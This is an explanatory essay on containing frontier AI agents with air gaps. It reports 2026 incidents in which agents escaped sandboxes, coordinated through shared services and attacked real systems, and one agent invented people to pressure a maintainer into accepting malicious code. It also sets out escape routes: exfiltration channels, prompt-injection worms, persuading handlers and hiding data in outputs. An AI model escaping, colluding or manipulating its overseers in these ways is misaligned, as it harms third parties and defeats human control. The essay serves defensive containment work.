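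OpenAI has since removed Artifactory from the environment. It now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, with independent network controls at the sandbox and the surrounding cluster. High-risk workloads can't reach the internet directly or through other systems, but they can get cached web content from a service when a task needs it. These controls are much tighter than before, but the environment still isn't air-gapped, and the caching service is now an obvious target for an agent.

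*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes another incident in September, when OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent contacted a remote chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of internet domains. The way out was again a supporting service. However, OpenAI was still introducing its new controls in late August, so the episode doesn't prove that the finished design fails.

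### Irregular: internet access left on by mistake

Irregular tests new models for AI developers before release. In one of its scenarios, a model had to help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into a production database. The engineers simulated the company's network, invented a company name, and gave the model that name and the internal addresses where it would find the target.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the invented name matched a real internet domain, which the engineers had missed because few people knew of it. The test environment also had unintended internet access. In most runs the model attacked the simulated company, but in a handful it attacked the real domain, apparently mistaking it for part of the test. Models exploited weaknesses there, extracted credentials and got into a production database. In one case, a model went to another site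 with a similar name and collected credentials that someone had posted publicly.

Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google were all involved in incidents of this kind. Irregular does not name its customers, but says their disclosures all trace back to the issue that one of them reported on July 30. Anthropic blamed human error involving an evaluation partner, according to the Harvard Gazette.

An air gap would have prevented all of the outside harm. The duplicate name would have been harmless because requests could not have reached the real domain. Any working block on outside traffic would also have been enough. This was a failure of setup, since nobody had to find an unknown flaw or defeat a control.

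The mistake was also much easier to find by checking the network than by watching the models. According to Irregular, the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At that rate, someone who read the full records of 1,000 randomly chosen simulations would have at least a 90 percent chance of finding no incidents. A single outbound request from the test machine before the first run would have revealed the open connection. This is a good reason to run an escape program like RAND's even when nobody expects the model to try to get out.

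An air gap would not have corrected the model's confusion about which systems it was allowed to attack. If the sealed room in the running example also held an unrelated project with a name similar to the imitation company's, an agent could make the same mistake and attack that project. The damage would stay in the room, but it could still ruin somebody's work or the test.

### AISI: internet access switched on deliberately

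AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) concerns a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. AISI tested seven models on them in 122 runs. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and because a human attacker would have it. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do.

On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. They then found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, dating back to July 25. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two, both in a single run.

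Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about 21 percent, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures probably don't show how often the models behave this way in general, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained activity, and some runs had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible without going out of bounds. However, AISI adds that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended.

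In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) credits Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas, with giving the warning. The agent targeted the project because the developer's email address used a domain it had seen among stored address lookups in its sandbox, and it wrongly concluded that the project would lead to the system it was supposed to attack.

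AISI is right that this was not a sandbox escape. Each agent ran in a virtual machine, and none tried to break out of it or attack AISI's systems. The sandbox protected AISI but not the people the agent contacted, because AISI had permitted the traffic.

A complete air gap would have stopped all 19 actions, because they all took place on the live internet. It would also have stopped the cooperation that AISI saw. One agent left public messages on the code-hosting site GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. This channel ran outside the boundary, unlike the message board at OpenAI. With the connection cut, the agents could still have looked for a shared service inside the boundary.

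An air gap would also have made detection easier. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the test as it ran, and its general monitoring raised the alarm only because Tor traffic looked odd. When a test has open internet access, an email to a stranger looks much like permitted traffic, but behind an air gap any attempt to contact an outside address is a warning sign, so a simple rule can detect it.

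AISI now intends to grant internet access only when it is justified, add detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, and monitor tests in real time. It already used such controls in its other evaluations. It also concludes that containment should hold even if a model tests its boundaries, which I think is the right lesson from all three cases.

### What an agent can learn without getting out

Information remains inside a sandbox even when its boundary is closed. In April 2026, three months before the incident, AISI published the OpenClaw experiment, in which an agent with restricted network access still identified its organization and operator. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* describes the clues in more detail. A username in the container's network settings led the agent to the operator's full name, and hardware identifiers revealed the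 cloud provider. One request to the internal model service returned the names of more than a thousand customised models, from which the agent worked out what AISI had been researching and when.

The researchers tried to harden the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to recover the same information. When they added a proxy to hide AISI's internal addresses, the agent bypassed it by connecting directly to external services and read AISI's domain name from their security certificates.

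An air gap would have closed that last route, though not the ones through local files, hardware and internal services. It would also have stopped the agent from sending what it learned to anyone outside over the network. Removing every clue may not help, because AISI warns that an unusually empty environment can itself suggest a test. An agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and the developers would then draw the wrong conclusion if nothing escaped.

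### The dispute over whether better sandboxes are enough

Security professionals disagree about what the incidents imply. Some think the sandboxes were badly configured and that competent engineers can fix them. Others think software isolation cannot hold an agent that is good at finding security flaws.

In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells software development environments, argues that the OpenAI incident would have gone very differently in a properly configured sandbox, and that buyers need a way to tell good sandboxes from bad ones. He favors a scheme that grades seven layers of a sandbox, including its network boundary and its handling of passwords. A layer scores 0 if nothing enforces its restriction, 1 if the program inside can ignore it, and 2 if software enforces it but an operator could change the settings. It scores 3 if the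 core of the operating system enforces the restriction irreversibly, and 4 if the restriction is structural.

Joshua Saxe, who used to lead AI security work at Meta, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew such incidents could happen and did not take the basic measures to prevent them. He includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Irregular and AISI in this criticism.

A lot of evidence supports this view. Irregular and AISI could have prevented their incidents by blocking a connection. OpenAI gave many workloads the same Artifactory password, and its staff let a test continue after linking it to suspicious activity. Green adds that OpenAI rebuilt the Artifactory server in July without fixing a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks.

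SandboxEscapeBench, a 2026 benchmark, found that language models could break out of containers by exploiting weaknesses in a container's setup. The security firm Trail of Bits concluded in August that an ordinary virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with strong cyber skills, and Schneier (2026) endorses that conclusion in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*. James Mickens, whose group designed Guillotine, told the Harvard Gazette that researchers need to make sandboxes harder to break out of, and that some people dismissed the problem as science fiction as recently as last year.

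The OpenAI case also supports this side, because the agents found several flaws in Artifactory that its developer did not know about, and no configuration checklist can include an undiscovered flaw. But configuration does determine what an agent gains by exploiting one. If Artifactory had held only hand-carried packages and had no outside connection, the same flaws would have given the agents control of a package server but no route to Hugging Face. The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to, since both have reason to remove connections from the services around an agent, and removing all of them, including the wireless ones, creates an air gap.

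Many of those taking part have something to sell. Coder benefits if customers believe a well-built sandbox is enough, and Trail of Bits earns money from security reviews. Saxe recently co-founded a company, Abundant Security. Irregular sells the kind of test that went wrong. It says better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents like its own, but it concedes that this may stop being true as models improve. That concession is a little more credible because it runs against Irregular's interest.

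CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports OpenAI's conclusion that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI also says that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT. This suggests that the test conditions contributed, but OpenAI made the measurement itself and also has an interest in reassuring customers. Even a hundredfold reduction might leave some agents misbehaving in a run of tens of thousands, and an agent that finds a way out can share it with the others.

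### Green's argument about connected agents

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, joined the dispute on September 30. He presents himself as an outsider to AI safety who is mostly trying to referee other people's arguments. He is concerned about what happens when many agents, each in its own sandbox, can exchange messages.

Green first describes what happened at OpenAI, where the agents found a way out through the one service they had permission to use, turned it into a message board and divided up the work. He then notes that OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will pass on self-replicating prompt injections. These are pieces of text that redirect a model that reads them and get it to send the text to others. Nobody has yet seen one spreading outside a laboratory.

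Green, quoted in Willison (2026), combines these findings. A computer worm needs a payload that takes over its host, and a host that carries the payload to the next one. A prompt injection can take over an agent, which can then carry the injection to another agent. At OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes left instructions in a shared store, and those instructions changed what the recipients did. Green argues that if the shared store were replaced with email, Slack, WhatsApp or shared documents, and the test runs with different people's personal agents, the result would have everything a worm needs.

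The argument against relying only on a sandbox around each agent is strong. A sandbox limits which files and machines an agent can touch, but the worm would spread through ordinary messages that the agent is allowed to read and send. Because no agent would have to escape its sandbox, fixing every flaw in the sandbox software would still leave this channel open.

The likelihood of such a worm is less clear. The OpenAI agents came from the same few models, had similar tasks and gained from cooperating, whereas personal agents have different owners, models and instructions. An injection that works on one might fail on most of the others. OpenAI's agents also ran without many of the safeguards of its products. But a worm doesn't need to succeed often to spread if each infected agent can write to hundreds of others.

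An air gap would stop this kind of worm from crossing the network boundary in either direction. The worm could still spread inside the air-gapped network between agents that share a package store, a mailbox or a set of documents. Air-gapping is not an option for personal agents, since people use them to send email and work with online documents.

*Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that the default settings of OpenAI's coding agent block network access and limit which files the agent can change, but that harmful actions remain possible. The agent could put malicious code in a file it is allowed to edit, and the user's own software might later run that code outside the sandbox. OpenAI therefore also relies on training the model to behave well. The same could happen in the running example, where the operator carries the agent's results out of the room on a disk and opens them on another computer.

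## What still crosses a complete air gap

Even with every network link removed, people must still bring in servers, software and tasks. They also take out results, since otherwise there would be little point in running the system. The machines themselves give off heat, sound and radio waves. There are countermeasures for all of these, but none is complete.

### Removable media and updates

Attackers have been crossing air gaps in conventional security for about two decades. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant after someone brought it in on a USB stick. Its instructions were built in, so it could do its damage without a connection to the people who wrote it.

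The security company ESET (2021) compared the 17 malicious frameworks (sets of attack tools) then known to target air-gapped networks. All of them used USB drives to move data in and out, and all did some form of spying. Even Stuxnet collected information about the engineering projects on the machines it infected. SecurityWeek reports that all 17 targeted Windows and that most relied on malicious shortcut files or on files that run automatically from the drive.

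The count of 17 is a minimum because it covers only frameworks that somebody had noticed. One of them, USBStealer, dates to at least 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. An attack that used a less visible route than a USB drive might have escaped notice altogether.

These attacks have continued since the review. According to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*, a group called GoldenJackal stole information from the air-gapped systems of European governments at least three times, again with USB drives. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025, linked to APT37, a hacking group backed by North Korea. *APT37 combines cloud storage and USB implants to infiltrate air-gapped systems* (Paganini, 2026) adds that the attackers sent commands through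 an ordinary cloud storage service and used a USB implant to reach the isolated machines.

The attackers in all these cases started outside the air gap and wanted to get in. An AI developer also has to worry about an attacker that starts inside, because the disk that carries results out can also carry out a harmful file.

ESET recommends removing or disabling USB ports, cleaning every drive before inserting it, preventing computers from running programs from removable drives, and checking the isolated system regularly for malware. It also advises against opening email on connected computers, since attackers often first break in through email. A laboratory could go further and use each disc in only one direction. Incoming discs would never leave the room, and outgoing discs would start blank and carry only numbers or plain text, which are much less likely than documents or programs to run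 code on the computer that opens them.

These measures reduce the number of ways a file can do harm, but the laboratory still has to let some files through, and cleaning software mostly detects known threats. Updates are particularly awkward because each one brings in new code from outside, but without them known flaws pile up inside the room, where an agent with strong cyber skills can look for them. The laboratory could import updates only between runs and test the rebuilt system before the agent starts, which at least keeps new code from arriving while the agent is active.

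### Hardware and software supply chains

An attacker who tampers with a server, network card, replacement disk or software package before delivery doesn't have to get past the air gap, because the laboratory brings the compromised item inside. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic lists supply-chain attacks and physical attacks among the six categories of threat to its model weights.

AI agents can now be a source of this risk as well as its target. In the AISI incident, an agent on the open internet tried to get malicious code into a public software project. If the maintainer had accepted it, a laboratory might have copied the altered package onto its internal mirror and carried it into a sealed room.

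For software, the usual countermeasures are to check each package's signature and hash, keep a fixed list of approved versions, and wait a few weeks before adopting a new one so that other users can find problems first. A signature shows who released a package and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the package was harmless when its author signed it. Hardware is harder to check. Staff can weigh a server, compare it with a photograph and look for extra parts, but these checks won't reveal a change inside a chip. Buying from ordinary stock, without telling the supplier where the machine will go, makes it harder to target the laboratory.

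The air gap still helps after a tampered part gets in. Whoever planted it can't send it new commands or receive stolen data over a network, so the part has to follow instructions fixed in advance or use one of the other ways across the gap. The part can still sabotage a test or weaken the monitor.

The model's weights are also imported software, and probably the hardest to inspect. They were trained elsewhere, usually on an enormous amount of internet text, and nobody can predict everything a model will do by reading its weights. If an attacker poisoned the training data, the unwanted behavior comes in with the weights. Checking the file's hash confirms only that it is the version the developer sent, not that the version is safe.

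Equipment also leaves the room, since manufacturers often want faulty parts back and old disks go to a recycler. Babcock and colleagues warned that an unsafe system might hide dormant copies of itself in device firmware. A full copy of a large model wouldn't fit in most firmware, but a small program that fetches or assists one might. The safest policy is to let no component leave intact, which means paying to replace parts that would otherwise go back under warranty.

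Anthropic has recently done a partial test of how a developer might manage this. In an October 19, 2026 update to its safety roadmap, it reported that it had prototyped its main workflows under extreme security practices and explored which systems would take longest to change for air-gapped operation. It had not focused on matching physical security controls, though it added a separate goal for physical security in data centres. The prototype can therefore test whether people can work in such an environment, but not whether the environment would keep out a tampered server.

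### Staff

People go in and out of an air-gapped site every day, and nobody can search their memories. RAND points out that a model's architecture, the design that the weights fit into, is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer". A password, a description of a security flaw or a short message from the agent could leave the same way. The weights are far too large to memorise, which is one reason RAND considers them more practical to protect than the architecture. Many more people also need to know the architecture to do their jobs.

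Staff can take things out deliberately, for money or under threat, or they can breach the gap by mistake. The technician in the earlier example, who connected a laptop for 20 minutes, meant no harm. The standard defenses are a short access list, searches at the door and a rule that two people must approve anything sensitive. Two-person approval works well against a single dishonest employee and reasonably well against a single careless one. It works less well if both people are in a hurry or have read the same persuasive report from the agent.

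Companies do not claim to have solved this problem. Anthropic's February report says that its protections are meant to withstand most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders, but not sophisticated insiders. It counts an insider as sophisticated if that person has standing access to the systems that handle the weights or can ask for temporary access. Because the definition depends on access rather than skill, it would cover many of the people working in a room like the one in the example.

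Anthropic's risk report six months later still excluded sophisticated insiders and state attackers with new exploit chains, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the document. Anthropic added that no frontier developer currently meets that bar.

The same report, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, describes how a few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an access key, then used models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, which they could reach for roughly two weeks. Anthropic learned of the breach through an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, and nobody took any model weights.

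According to ai.rud.is, roughly 50,000 people worked on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms through vendors over about a year, and only the vendors had vetted them. Those platforms were connected, so the case isn't evidence of how well air gaps work, but it shows that a list of trusted people can be longer than it looks. A laboratory that counts the people who could affect a sealed room should include the cleaners, the repair engineers and whoever packs the disks.

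Anthropic also plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI systems analyze them for worrying behavior by insiders, "both human and AI". It hopes to get close to this by January 2027. Such records could reveal someone copying files at night, but they would not reveal an engineer who reads a paragraph on a screen, remembers it and repeats it at home.

### Physical emissions

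Every running computer emits energy, and laboratory researchers have shown that software can vary these emissions to send a signal through sound, light, heat, magnetic fields or radio waves. These channels are generally slow and short-range, and they need equipment prepared in advance, typically a compromised machine on one side of the gap and a nearby receiver on the other.

Shielding and distance are the main defenses. A shielded room blocks much of the radio energy, and a wide controlled area around it keeps receivers away. Removing speakers and keeping phones out, as RAND recommends, eliminates much of the equipment that is convenient for sending or receiving signals. But shielding can deteriorate, and every door, pipe and power cable needs an opening in it, so engineers need to measure what gets out rather than rely on the specification.

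For most laboratories, leaking data through emissions seems a smaller worry than the disk. All 17 frameworks in ESET's review used USB drives, which suggests that even well-funded attackers found them an easier way across. An agent signaling by emissions would also need a receiver outside the room, so it would need someone's help or control of another device nearby. Babcock and colleagues mention speculation that a very capable system could make ordinary hardware act as a radio, but they consider more familiar software flaws more pressing. Still, nobody can list every possible emission in advance, so it matters how much damage a slow leak could do.

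### How size protects weights but not messages

The time to send a file is its size in bits divided by the speed of the channel. For *S* bytes and a speed of *r* bits per second,

*t* = 8*S* / *r*.

One terabyte of weights is 8 trillion bits. Sending it at 1 gigabit per second, a common speed for an office network, takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Over a channel a million times slower, it takes about 250 years.

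| What leaves | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 1 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 254 years |
| The same weights compressed to 250 gigabytes | 33 minutes | 23 days | 63 years |
| Message, 10 kilobytes | Under a millisecond | 0.08 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Encryption key, 256 bits | Under a microsecond | Under a millisecond | 0.26 seconds |

A leak of 1 kilobit per second is almost useless for stealing the weights, because the model would be obsolete long before the thief had a usable copy. The same leak can release a 10-kilobyte message in 80 seconds. That is several pages of text, enough for a set of passwords, a description of a security flaw or instructions to another agent. Even at 1 bit per second, an encryption key would get out in just over four minutes.

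Slow leaks add up. A hundred separate channels at 1 kilobit per second would carry a terabyte in about two and a half years, so a limit needs to cover the total rather than each channel. Removable media can be much faster. Someone who takes ten minutes to carry a one-terabyte drive out of the building moves data at about 13 gigabits per second, so a limit on network speed needs to go with a limit on what people can carry.

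A one-way link for logs also needs a limit on how much data it can carry. At 1 gigabit per second, an agent that controls a machine on the sending side could write the weights into the log in an afternoon. The weights would still be on an isolated network, but probably one with a different guard and different staff.

Someone can also copy part of the model's ability without exporting its large weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and they produce a real improvement on tests of high-risk skills. If each transcript took up 100 kilobytes, 10,000 of them would total one gigabyte, a thousandth the size of the weights in the example, and would cross a 1-megabit-per-second link in about two hours. The copy would usually be worse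 than the original, and an air gap makes the transcripts hard to collect, but a laboratory that exports complete transcripts on disks should guard them as carefully as other sensitive files.

### Anthropic's limits on outgoing data

Anthropic has used the size of its models to make theft slower and easier to detect since May 2025, although its networks are not air-gapped. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can flow out of the computing environments that hold the weights. If the security systems detect unusual traffic that suggests theft, they can block it. Anthropic aimed to lower the limits over time until even a thief with deep access to its systems would have great difficulty copying out the weights before being detected.

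The company said building the controls had also forced it to learn how data was leaving its internal systems. That may be a large part of the controls' value, since a laboratory can't limit data flows it doesn't know about.

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the egress controls first among ten security measures. By then Anthropic was describing its weights as "multi-terabyte", and it claimed that the controls make large-scale theft slower and easier to detect. As ai.rud.is notes, the August 2026 report still listed the controls, but Anthropic withheld its caveats on six of the ten measures from the public version. It's therefore unclear whether any of those caveats concern the egress controls.

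Neither the 2025 announcement nor the February list gives the actual speed, so outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take. The limits also only delay a theft. If it would take 93 days and nobody looks at the traffic in that time, the thief still gets the whole model.

Like RAND's rate limits, these controls do little against an agent that only needs to send commands. An air gap permits no outgoing traffic, so it blocks keys and commands as well as weights, except for anything that gets out through the other crossings.

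### Answers that people act on

The last thing to cross the gap is the system's answers, which the laboratory built it to produce. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that an Oracle AI's answers affect the world through the people who act on them.

An air-gapped agent that wants a network connection can try to persuade its operator to provide one. For example, it could write in its report that the test stopped at step 19 because a package was missing from the mirror, and that a ten-minute connection would save a week of work. This might even be true. If the operator has a deadline and a colleague agrees that ten minutes seems safe, the operator may open the connection, which ends the air gap without anyone breaking in.

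The agent could also, without asking for anything, supply a useful program containing a flaw that only another copy of the model would know how to exploit.

A capable system could get out by persuasion only if several conditions hold. Somebody must read what it writes. That person, alone or with others the system can influence, must be able to change something that matters outside. The system must find words that lead them to do it, and no later check must stop them. Developers can work on each condition separately, so a very persuasive system doesn't automatically succeed. For example, it gains nothing by convincing someone to connect the room if that person has no key, no cable and no authority over anyone who does.

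For a long time, the main evidence on whether an AI's words could persuade someone to release it came from the AI-box experiment, a game devised by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. One person plays a confined AI and another plays its gatekeeper. They talk by text, and the "AI" wins if the gatekeeper agrees to let it out. Yudkowsky reported winning some games as the AI and losing others. Babcock and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that human factors make an AI difficult to contain.

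The AI-box games are weak evidence. There were very few of them, the players were volunteers who already found the idea interesting, and the conversations stayed secret, so nobody else can check why the gatekeepers gave in. A gatekeeper in a game also risks at most some money and embarrassment. The games make it plausible that a determined person can talk somebody out of a firm commitment, as salespeople and fraudsters had already shown, but they provide no estimate of how often an AI could do this to trained staff.

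### What the persuasion experiments add

There is now much better evidence on AI persuasion, although it addresses a different question. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in an online survey rated a statement about UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to research them, and could win cash prizes.

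The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but the AI still moved opinions 4.1 points further. Among people who initially opposed a statement, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI came to support it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

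In another experiment, professional fundraisers and an AI each tried to persuade people to donate some of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased donations by more than three times as much as the fundraisers did. This is closer to the containment problem because people gave up their own money rather than just moving a slider.

The AI's advantage seems to come largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and people could barely tell which persuaders had made things up.

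The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, about ten months later for most of them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect, and neither did the AI in the donation experiment.

These results are weak evidence that a system could persuade a handler to open an air gap. The participants weren't told to resist persuasion and had no reason to suspect an attempt to escape. They lost nothing by agreeing more with a policy statement and very little by giving a penny to charity, whereas a handler who connected a sealed room would break a rule that their job depends on. Under a two-person rule, the system would also have to convince a second person.

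Other differences make the laboratory more dangerous than the survey. Handlers may work with a system for months, and they rely on it for technical judgments they can't easily check. The system may also know something about them. *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the AISI study described earlier, showed that an agent can find its operator's full name. It isn't clear how much such knowledge would help a system persuade its handlers, because *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting findings on personalised messages. One earlier study found messages tailored to a person's psychological profile significantly more persuasive, and another found only small effects. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that misaligned systems could influence the people who audit them.

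The experiments suggest some practical rules. A laboratory could limit the length and speed of the system's replies and impose a waiting period before anyone acts on a request to loosen the boundary. Support for the waiting period is limited, because the follow-up came months later and doesn't show how much of the effect would remain after a week. It would also help to separate the people who talk with the system from the people who can change its connections, and to give the second group a short written request from their colleagues instead of the system's own text.

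Slowing the system to human speed is not enough, however. The restricted AI sent 55 words every 92 seconds, or about 30 bits per second at six characters per word, and it was still as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world. A limit that low would protect a terabyte of weights for thousands of years, but it would not stop the AI from making a persuasive argument.

### Narrowing the output to a few bits

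One obvious response is to cut the output much further. Babcock and colleagues suggest that the most dangerous systems use communication protocols that keep messages too simple to manipulate anyone. They consider this a promising area and cite Yampolskiy's proposals for channels so limited that even a superintelligence couldn't trick an operator into doing something dangerous.

A system that can send *k* bits can choose among 2^*k* messages. One yes/no answer is one bit and allows two messages, while ten answers allow 1,024. A choice between two messages cannot contain an argument, a threat or a bribe, particularly if the operators wrote both messages beforehand.

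This works well for the running example, at least in theory. The laboratory wants to know how far the agent got through the imitation company. If the attack has 32 steps, the result is a whole number from 0 to 32, which fits in six bits. A display could show only that number, and the operator could write it on a card without taking any disk out of the room.

But a narrow output can still be false. The agent controls a server cabled to the scoring machine, so it might be able to change a score of 28 to 9. A single false bit can do great harm if the question was "is this system safe to connect?" Something the system can't influence therefore has to check the bits.

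For some problems, a program can check the system's answer so that nobody has to read it. A small program inside the room can verify a mathematical proof, even one thousands of lines long, and the only information that leaves is that the theorem is true. The checking program has to be correct, since the system could look for a flaw in it instead of a proof. For most questions, including whether a research plan is wise or a piece of code has a hidden weakness, no such program exists, and a person has to read the answer to judge it.

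Bits also add up over many answers. A laboratory that asks 20 yes/no questions every working day receives about 5,000 bits in a year, or 625 bytes, about as much as a long paragraph of text. The system couldn't easily write prose this way, because the operators choose the questions, but it could leak a key to an accomplice who sees the answers. It could also steer a project by answering honestly almost every time and lying about the two or three choices that matter most. Operators should therefore limit the total number of bits as well as the number per answer, and be wary of chains of questions in which each answer determines the next question.

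Showing developers only the score removes most of the system's usefulness. They can't find out why the agent failed at step 19, what it tried before that, or whether it cheated, and they can't use its code, explanations or research. Babcock and colleagues note that even intrusion detection might need to censor the details of an incident, because a person reading the alert could see text that the AI system wrote into a log.

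Laboratories that want longer answers can filter them instead, for example by having a second model rewrite the text before anyone sees it. This tends to destroy messages hidden in the exact choice of words. Babcock and colleagues suggested adding noise to outputs for the same purpose. Anthropic already does something similar to hinder distillation. According to ai.rud.is, a smaller model shortens and rephrases some of the text that Anthropic's Fable 5 model produces between its uses of tools, although Anthropic calls these defenses "not yet highly robust". But rewriting keeps the meaning, so a persuasive argument still reaches the reader.

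Another filter, a prototype described in Anthropic's October roadmap update, tests whether outputs come from a specific set of model weights. This could expose an intruder who has taken over an inference server and is hiding stolen data in its replies, because the replies would no longer match what the model would have produced. A misleading report that the model wrote itself would match, so the test would not catch it.

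## What isolation costs in usefulness, upkeep and test accuracy

Limiting a system's answers to a few bits makes it much less useful, but the air gap has drawbacks even if the laboratory lets longer answers out. It rules out most commercial uses, the sealed site is expensive to maintain, and tests inside it can give wrong results.

### Which stages can run behind an air gap

A public chatbot receives its questions over the internet, so disconnecting its servers would end the service. Agents depend on connections even more, since people want them to answer email, compare current prices or work on a company's online systems. A customer with its own hardware can run a model in isolation, as intelligence agencies do. But the developer usually has to give the customer a copy of the weights and can no longer watch for misuse.

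Air gaps are much more practical before a model's release than after. A dangerous-capability test has few users and a limited set of inputs, so it has fairly little need for a connection. The risk is also high, because the model's safeguards are often switched off. The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* reports that experts recommend air-gapped networks for such tests.

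US government advice is less strict. On October 16, 2026, three federal bodies published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they recommend a strict allowlist, with any necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway, which amounts to a well-guarded sandbox with permitted connections.

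Some training can also run offline. In the first stage, a model learns from a fixed collection of data, which staff can copy in beforehand. In later stages, agents often practise tasks with tools, which resembles testing and carries similar risks. OpenAI's agents were already leaving each other notes during a training run in May. The later stages can run behind an air gap if the laboratory has local copies of every tool and service the tasks need.

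Quarantine after an incident is another good use of isolation, because nobody should be relying on a suspect system anyway. However, the laboratory has to build an isolated room in advance, with enough accelerators to run the model. Even the SL5 Task Force's goal of activating its protections within six months of a decision would be far too slow for an incident already under way.

### The work of keeping a sealed site running

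Somebody has to decide which packages go on the local mirror, copy them, screen them and carry them in. A researcher who needs one more package may wait days for an install that takes seconds on a connected computer.

Isolation also delays security patches. Suppose the laboratory in the running example imports updates every two weeks, between runs, and holds each new version for three weeks in case other users find malicious code in it. A patch would then reach the room about four weeks after its release on average, and five weeks at worst. The laboratory could waive the holding period for urgent patches, but an attacker could then disguise a malicious update as an urgent one.

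The SL5 draft's two-person rule is expensive if the room operates around the clock. Staffing it with two people for all 168 hours of the week takes 336 hours of work, or more than eight full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and illness. Those people also need access to the room, which makes it harder to keep the access list short.

Hardware costs rise because an isolated site needs its own identity servers, monitoring equipment and spare parts. The accelerators are probably the largest expense. If tests keep them busy only a quarter of the time, each useful hour costs about four times as much as on a fully used cluster. The developer can't easily lend them to a connected project between tests, since staff would have to inspect and rebuild the machines before returning them to the site.

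Isolation conflicts most directly with training a model across several sites. In the simplest method, the sites finish each training step by exchanging updates about as large as the model's weights. Exchanging one terabyte would take 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, so 10,000 exchanges would take about two and a half years. At 400 gigabits per second, they would take a little over two days. Engineers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, but they still need a fast link.

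A link that fast could also carry the weights out in seconds. One uncompressed exchange would move 20 times RAND's example of a yearly data limit for SL4. The developer therefore has to put both sites and the line between them inside the boundary, or train at one site. The SL5 draft requires each Weight Enclave to stay within one facility, which favors training at one site.

The incidents of 2026 give some idea of how much time stronger containment can take. Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for "several weeks", according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused some higher-risk training exercises for several weeks, according to Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*. AISI took about two months to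 resume most of its testing. These figures come from repairing connected systems after a failure, so they don't show what an air-gapped site would cost each year.

### Why AISI left internet access on

AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the misuse filters to match the conditions of a real attack, which it describes as common practice in evaluations of frontier AI. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models but says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

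Realistic tests matter because isolation can make an agent look less capable than it is. If the agent in the running example stops at step 19 because the mirror lacks a common attack tool, its score reflects the mirror's limits more than its own. A developer might then release a model that could have finished the attack with a normal connection. The laboratory can add the missing tool and repeat the run, but it may not know what else is missing.

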